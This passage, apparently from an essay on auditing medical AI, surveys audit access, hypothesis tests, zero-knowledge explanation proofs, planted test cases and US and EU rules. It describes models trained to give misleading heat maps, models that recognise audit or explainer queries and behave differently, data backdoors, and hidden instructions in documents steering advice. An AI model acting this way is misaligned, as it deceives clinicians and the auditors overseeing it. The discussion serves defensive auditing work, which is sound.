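| Clinical limits | Stop extreme values, not small changes | None | None | Distort the records of very ill patients |
| Noise test | Detects many attacks on the prediction, but no adaptive attack tested | None | Noise weakened one image attack | False alarms |
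| Readable model | False entries still work but are easier to trace | Leaves little to hide, except through related inputs | Needs no written reasons | Unsuitable for raw scans, easier to game |
| Coded fields only | False values still work | None | Blocks instructions hidden in documents | Loses the content of letters and notes |

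## Auditing and regulating a model that cannot yet be read

Many of the technical defences work only if whoever trains the model applies them honestly, so hospitals and regulators need ways to check. An auditor can't read an opaque model's decision rule, but can check how the model behaves on chosen cases, which version is running, what inputs it received, and whether the explanation on the screen came from that version.

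The model's version is the easiest thing to check. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing the file almost certainly changes the string. If the vendor publishes the hash of the model that a regulator tested, a hospital can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. This doesn't work if the model runs on the vendor's servers, where the hospital sees only the outputs.

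Hashes can also protect inputs. If the scanner records a hash of each image when it is taken, the hospital can later confirm that the model received the same file. This check would detect an intruder's edits to a stored scan, but not a patch that an eye doctor had fixed to the camera lens or a false code that a billing department had entered.

### What each kind of access reveals

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add a third kind of access to the black-box and white-box kinds. They call it outside-the-box access, and it covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. For an auditor who suspects a misleading explanation, the differences are roughly these:

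| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit cases, collect outputs and explanations | Whether a suspected cue changes the output | A trigger that nobody tries, or a model that recognises test cases |
| Parameters | Compute gradients, rerun the explanation method, examine activity inside the model | Whether the displayed map came from this model, and how easily an attack can change it | Why the model produces that map |
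| Training records | Read the code, data descriptions and internal tests | Whether the developer trained the model to produce particular maps | Whatever the developer left out or falsified |

Casper and colleagues object to audits that only query a model because an auditor cannot try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor picks. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

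An auditor who has the model's parameters can look for information inside it. Suppose a hospital suspects that a classifier relies on which scanner took the image. The auditor runs scans through the classifier, records the activity of an inner layer, and trains a small second model to predict which scanner was used from that activity. *Toward universal representations of the living* recommends this kind of test for imaging models. If the second model fails, the classifier probably isn't using the scanner. Success is weaker evidence that it is, since a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output.

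Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries show directly what the system does, work for any model design and don't expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions, but they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process.

They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. Suppose an insurer claims that its model doesn't favour premium patients. The auditor submits pairs of records that differ only in the insurance plan, and the decision differs in ten pairs, each time in favour of the premium patient. If neither plan had an advantage, all ten would point the same way with probability

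$$2 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.002$$

so the auditor can reject the claim. The threshold for rejection, which the auditor sets beforehand, determines how often an honest insurer would face a false accusation.

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, also favour querying the model. They say that vendors rarely share code and parameters, and that testing the model on new cases brings most of the benefit of having them. They give low priority to obtaining the full training data, because errors on those data have little to do with errors in use.

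Liu and colleagues mainly want to find honest mistakes, and a hospital can find many of these by running its own cases through the model. This test is much less effective against a vendor that has trained its network to produce false heat maps, because the diagnoses remain accurate. Access to the parameters may not expose the deception either, since an auditor who recomputes the map gets the same false one. The training code would show the extra term that produced it. An audit therefore needs more access when the auditor has reason to distrust the developer.

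According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the most capable general models can often only query them, and only at the developer's discretion. This affects any hospital whose assistant runs on such a model. But an organisation that deploys someone else's model often has more evidence than it may realise. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists its logs, the hidden instructions in force and the documents the model retrieved. With these records, a hospital could find an instruction planted in a referral letter without understanding how the model works.

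Vendors can also give auditors access to a model without letting them copy its parameters. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the vendor's servers or inviting them to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already see confidential records, bound by contracts and subject to legal penalties. Testing on the vendor's servers still needs research, because some requests that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

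### Testing explanations against decisions

An auditor without the parameters could still compare explanations with decisions. If LIME's weighted sum predicts refusals for similar patients whom the model approves, something is wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases such a check needs. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation. An explanation consists of a simple rule $g_x$ and a region $R_x$ of similar patients for whom the rule should hold. Its error is

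$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\big]$$

which is the share of patients in the region for whom the simple rule and the model disagree. To estimate it, the auditor needs several other patients from the same region, and they prove that smaller regions require more data.

A simplified example shows how fast the numbers grow. Suppose that an explanation applies to patients who resemble this one on 20 unrelated measurements, and that half of all patients are similar enough on any one of them. The share who are similar enough on all 20 is

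$$0.5^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050{,}000}$$

so the auditor would need about a million patients to expect a single match. Real measurements are correlated, which helps, but a scan has tens of thousands of pixels. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that patients who pool their decisions and explanations could never audit a complex model this way, and that someone with more access has to do it. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, which defines no such region.

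An auditor who is allowed to submit invented patients can place them all in the right region, but a model that detects explainer queries could process them differently from real patients.

Some explanations help an auditor much more than others. *XAudit* (2022) studies how explanations help auditors find out which features a model is sensitive to, and finds counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision, extremely helpful. The earlier scoring rule, with weights of 0.6 for severity and 0.4 for coded comorbidity, shows why. It refused a patient with a severity of 0.5 and a comorbidity of 0.3. The most similar patient it would approve has values of about 0.592 and 0.362. The differences, 0.092 and 0.062, are in the same ratio as the weights, so one honest explanation reveals the relative weight of each input. A dishonest insurer could name a different approved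 patient. The auditor could confirm that approval with one query, but would need many more to check that no approved patient was closer.

### Proving which model produced an explanation

Cryptography lets a vendor prove some facts about a model without disclosing it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the network's design is public but its weights stay secret. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that reveals nothing about them but ties the owner to them, because no other weights would fit it. For each case, the owner then returns a prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The recipient can use the proof to check that the owner calculated the explanation correctly from the committed weights, without seeing them.

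LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a dishonest owner could draw many sets and keep the one that gives the most flattering explanation. ExpProof prevents this by having the owner commit to a secret random number in advance and the customer send another. The software generates the copies from the sum of the two numbers, which neither side can control.

Fitting LIME's weighted sum inside a proof would be slow, so the proof only checks that the owner's solution is close to the best one. Let $\ell(w)$ be the error of the owner's solution and $\ell(w^*)$ the lowest possible error. Optimisation theory supplies a number $g$ that is easy to compute and never exceeds $\ell(w^*)$, so

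$$\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) \;\le\; \ell(w) - g \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

If the owner's error is within $\varepsilon$ of $g$, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error, so the proof does not require finding the best solution.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three non-medical datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 inputs. Producing a proof for a small neural network took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. But these networks had two layers of 16 units, so they had fewer than a thousand parameters, whereas a network like CheXNet has about 7 million. The proof also has to cover the model's output for each of LIME's 300 altered copies. It is not yet known whether the method would be practical for scans.

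ExpProof stops an owner from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from quietly changing the model after an audit. It does not make the explanation faithful. The hypothetical insurer's model, which applied a harmless rule to LIME's synthetic records, could still pass. The insurer would commit to the whole model, including its ability to recognise those records, and the proof would correctly confirm that LIME had produced the misleading result. The model's design is public and a separate detector would look suspicious, so the insurer would probably have to train this behaviour into a single network. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prevent manipulation built into the model, and say that preventing it would require a proof of training.

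*ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The developer proves that the model was trained on a committed dataset using the declared procedure. A developer who had secretly added a term to shape the explanations couldn't produce a valid proof for ordinary training. But a developer could plant a backdoor in the data and then train honestly on it, so someone still has to examine the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes proofs about how well a model generalises, explicitly excludes developers who choose or forge the dataset.

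### A clinical audit, step by step

Liu and colleagues adapted their medical audit from a general procedure for AI developers. The audit has five steps, which both vendors and hospitals can carry out. The pneumonia classifier that relied on the marker printed by a portable X-ray machine can serve as an example.

The auditors start by writing down what the classifier is for and what effect it should have. If the vendor intended it for emergency departments but this hospital also uses it in intensive care, the auditors have a reason to test it separately on intensive care patients.

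Auditors then map where the classifier fits into patient care, list what could go wrong and rank the risks. The auditors of a hip-fracture detector scored each risk from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. On the same scales, a missed pneumonia could score 4 for severity, and 4 for frequency if it happened several times a day. The framework allows a third score for how easily staff would notice the failure, but the hip-fracture auditors left it out because staff couldn't easily detect most of the risks. Liu and colleagues stress that the combined score only ranks risks and doesn't measure safety.

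Next, the auditors collect documents and data, including the model's version, earlier test results, heat maps and a description of how images reach the model. They might first learn from this description that one kind of machine prints a marker.

Testing is the most important part. The auditors look for features that the wrong answers share, and might notice that many of the scans that caused false alarms contain the marker. They also compare accuracy between groups of patients and between machines. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends tracking results by scanner manufacturer and image quality as well as by age and sex, and a shortcut like this one would appear in those comparisons. Small groups and many comparisons produce false leads, so the auditors should confirm any difference on new cases. They can also alter the input, for example by covering the marker or adding it to scans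 of healthy patients.

In the last step, the developer and the hospital decide what to do. The developer can retrain the model or move its threshold. The hospital can't change the model, but it can add human checks, limit the model's use or withdraw it.

Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because such a process predicts future mistakes. Their audit would therefore record a failure if the classifier detected a patient's pneumonia from the marker, while an audit that counted only wrong diagnoses would miss it.

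#### Recomputing the explanation

The procedure assumes a cooperative vendor. To guard against a dishonest one, someone other than the vendor should rerun the stated explanation method on the deployed model and compare the result with what the doctor saw. This would expose software that displays a different map from the one it computes.

An audit has to test a precise claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a stated accuracy after the tester adds a specified kind of noise. For explanations, Sarpong and Commey trace most differences between attribution methods to five choices: how the method represents a missing feature, which reference it uses, what path it follows from the reference to the patient, how it draws altered copies, and what quantity it passes back through the network. If the vendor doesn't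 report the choices that apply to its method, two honest experts could compute different maps, and neither could tell whether the vendor's was wrong.

Matching maps show only that the vendor ran its method as stated. The auditor would also need to test the method, for instance by randomizing the network's weights, hiding highlighted regions, or computing Zhang and colleagues' prediction-saliency correlation on altered scans.

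#### Showing doctors what would change the answer

Counterfactual images are another way to find out what a classifier uses. Software alters a picture until the classifier's output changes, and physicians describe what is different. DeGrave and colleagues, who had found that the COVID-19 models relied on laterality markers, later applied this method to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Dermatologists who examined the images found that the classifiers used the pattern of pigment in the mole, as doctors do, but also the photograph's colour balance and the texture of the surrounding skin, which a heat map couldn't have singled out.

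DeGrave and colleagues made their images with a generative model, which is itself opaque. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that a change in such an image may reflect what the generator tends to draw rather than what the classifier uses. One of the generators they tested turned varied scans into very similar images.

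Their own method needs no generator. It first hides parts of each image that the classifier labels diseased to find a small set of pixels that is enough for that label. For an image labelled healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and shifts the pixels in a small patch towards the values in that image's set until the label changes. At the similarity limits the team reports, this worked for 85 per cent of 560 brain MRI images and 67 per cent of 277 skin images. Generators succeeded more often on the skin images at looser limits, but they changed much more of each image.

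A counterfactual very close to the original image may not explain the original diagnosis. Attacks can change many networks' answers with medically meaningless alterations, so a small patch that changes the diagnosis may show only that the classifier is fragile, which is still useful to know. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

### Planted cases and the number of reviews

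Auditors can also plant test cases with known answers among ordinary ones. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes testing with deliberately difficult, corrupted or synthetic cases, and compares the synthetic ones to the dummy objects that hospitals scan to check their machines. Submitting the cases through the normal workflow makes it harder for a vendor to prepare for the test. If some contain a cover-up attack, the test also measures whether reviewers notice it. The hospital has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on the results or sends a bill.

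Planted cases test the system, but finding real tampering requires reviewing real cases. If a share $p$ of cases is altered and the auditor reviews $n$ at random, the chance of including at least one altered case is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.01$, the auditor needs 299 reviews. This assumes that reviewers recognise every altered case they see. If they recognise only half, $p$ falls to 0.005 in the formula and the number of reviews rises to 598.

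An auditor can estimate the detection rate, taken here as half, by planting cases for reviewers to catch. If reviewers caught 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. At 27 per cent, the auditor would need about 1,100 reviews. Clinicians' ordinary vigilance is a poor substitute for this measurement, since almost none of the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study suspected systematic steering.

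False alarms add to the work. In 598 reviews, the auditor would expect to see about six altered cases and recognise three of them. If reviewers also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unaltered cases, they would raise about six false alarms, so two-thirds of all flags would be wrong. The hospital would have to compare each flagged scan with the original from the scanner or examine the patient again.

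Auditors can find tampering more efficiently by sampling cases where someone had a motive to tamper than by sampling at random. Suppose tampering is concentrated among claims that barely qualify for payment, and 5 per cent of these claims are altered. An auditor who samples only these claims needs 59 reviews to include an altered case and 119 to recognise one. A cheat who knew this would aim for a higher score to avoid review, so part of the sample should stay random.

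These numbers also depend on reviewers being able to recognise every kind of tampering at least some of the time. If nobody can see a cover-up in the scan or its heat map, reviewers won't find it, however many reviews they do.

### What hospitals have tried

Local testing has the best record. *Toward universal representations of the living* cites an external validation of a widely used sepsis model. The model's risk estimates were inaccurate, and it raised many alerts but missed many cases of sepsis at the usual threshold. The evaluators found this by comparing the model's output with patients' outcomes, without knowing how the model worked.

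Less evidence supports the full audit. The hip-fracture audit took place before clinical use. The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the audit found barriers to using the detector, including a drop in the share of fractures detected at the threshold chosen in advance. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) is a protocol, without results, for auditing DERM, a system that sorts patients with suspected skin cancer, at a Birmingham hospital trust that already used it. The British government separately commissioned an evaluation of DERM at four sites, according to NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*. During DERM's early use in two hospitals, its developer replaced the algorithm with another version, so earlier results might not have applied after the change.

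Doctors already report the side effects of drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* proposes monitoring medical algorithms the same way after approval and allowing for recalls. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* describes how this might work in an imaginary hospital. Staff link each complaint to the model version in use and review it with similar cases. One severe event or a cluster of similar ones starts a formal investigation. A useful log would also keep the input, the output, the explanation as displayed, and the doctor's first and final decisions. Without these records, investigators couldn't tell whether the explanation was false or the doctor ignored a true one.

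None of these works reports a hospital that planted tampered scans, had outsiders recompute explanations or demanded a cryptographic proof. The steps aimed at honest errors have had some practical use, but those aimed at deception are still proposals or laboratory work.

### The American rule on reviewable advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must let health professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. It also must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs, so a vendor can't avoid regulation by adding a heat map to an X-ray classifier. The independent-review condition matters for risk scores based on health records and for language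 models that advise doctors.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency recommends that vendors describe in plain language the software's purpose and inputs, the logic or method behind its advice, the data used to develop it, and the validation results. It also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This widens the exemption in practice. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but vendors usually follow it.

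Although the statute's reference to the basis of the recommendation seems to require a faithful explanation, a language model can cite a guideline and three facts about the patient, all of which a doctor can review, even if a hidden instruction produced the advice. The rule is still defensible for a familiar choice between two antibiotics, because a doctor who checks the guideline and the patient's record has good reasons for the treatment, however the model produced the advice. That defense fails for a risk score that combines forty measurements, because the doctor has no separate way to calculate the risk and can only judge whether the listed factors seem sensible.

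### The European duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. This covers much diagnostic software. As Cen and Alur note, providers of high-risk systems must show before sale that their systems meet the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a substantial change. Each system must keep logs and be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee it must be able to stay aware of automation bias.

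The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, including through poisoned training data, tampered models and adversarial examples. This duty clearly covers an intruder who edits a scan, but it is hard to apply to a dermatologist who alters a photograph they are authorised to submit, or to a vendor that manipulates its own model. The Act's examples of outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so a vendor could also argue that the duty does not cover an attack that changes only the heat map.

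A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The duties now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, which include pricing health insurance and deciding who is eligible for public health care. Existing medical device law still applies in the meantime. The date for devices may matter less than it seems, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to stop most of these duties from applying to medical devices directly.

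People affected by certain decisions based on the listed uses of AI also have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient refused treatment by a public authority could invoke this right, but a patient whose X-ray was misread generally could not, because medical devices are not on the list.

### Whether the rules reward plausible or faithful explanations

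Neither the American nor the European law defines faithfulness or sets a test for it. The clearest official definition is a voluntary principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under that principle, which Casper and colleagues quote, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process.

The legal test is whether a doctor can review, interpret or use what the software provides, and a vendor can meet it with a plausible explanation, such as heat maps that match radiologists' outlines and a survey in which doctors found them clear. A competitor whose faithful map highlighted a printed marker in the corner of the image would look worse to a buyer, at least until someone tested both models at another hospital. The rules allow faithful explanations but give vendors little reason to prefer them.

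Regulators could change this before anyone can read the models. They could require vendors to name the explanation method and its settings before testing, and to let an outside laboratory recompute explanations from the deployed version. Vendors would also have to report what happens to the explanations when the laboratory randomizes the weights, removes the highlighted evidence or tampers with the input. If the explanations failed these tests, the vendor could still sell the model on its measured accuracy but could not present the explanations as a safety feature.
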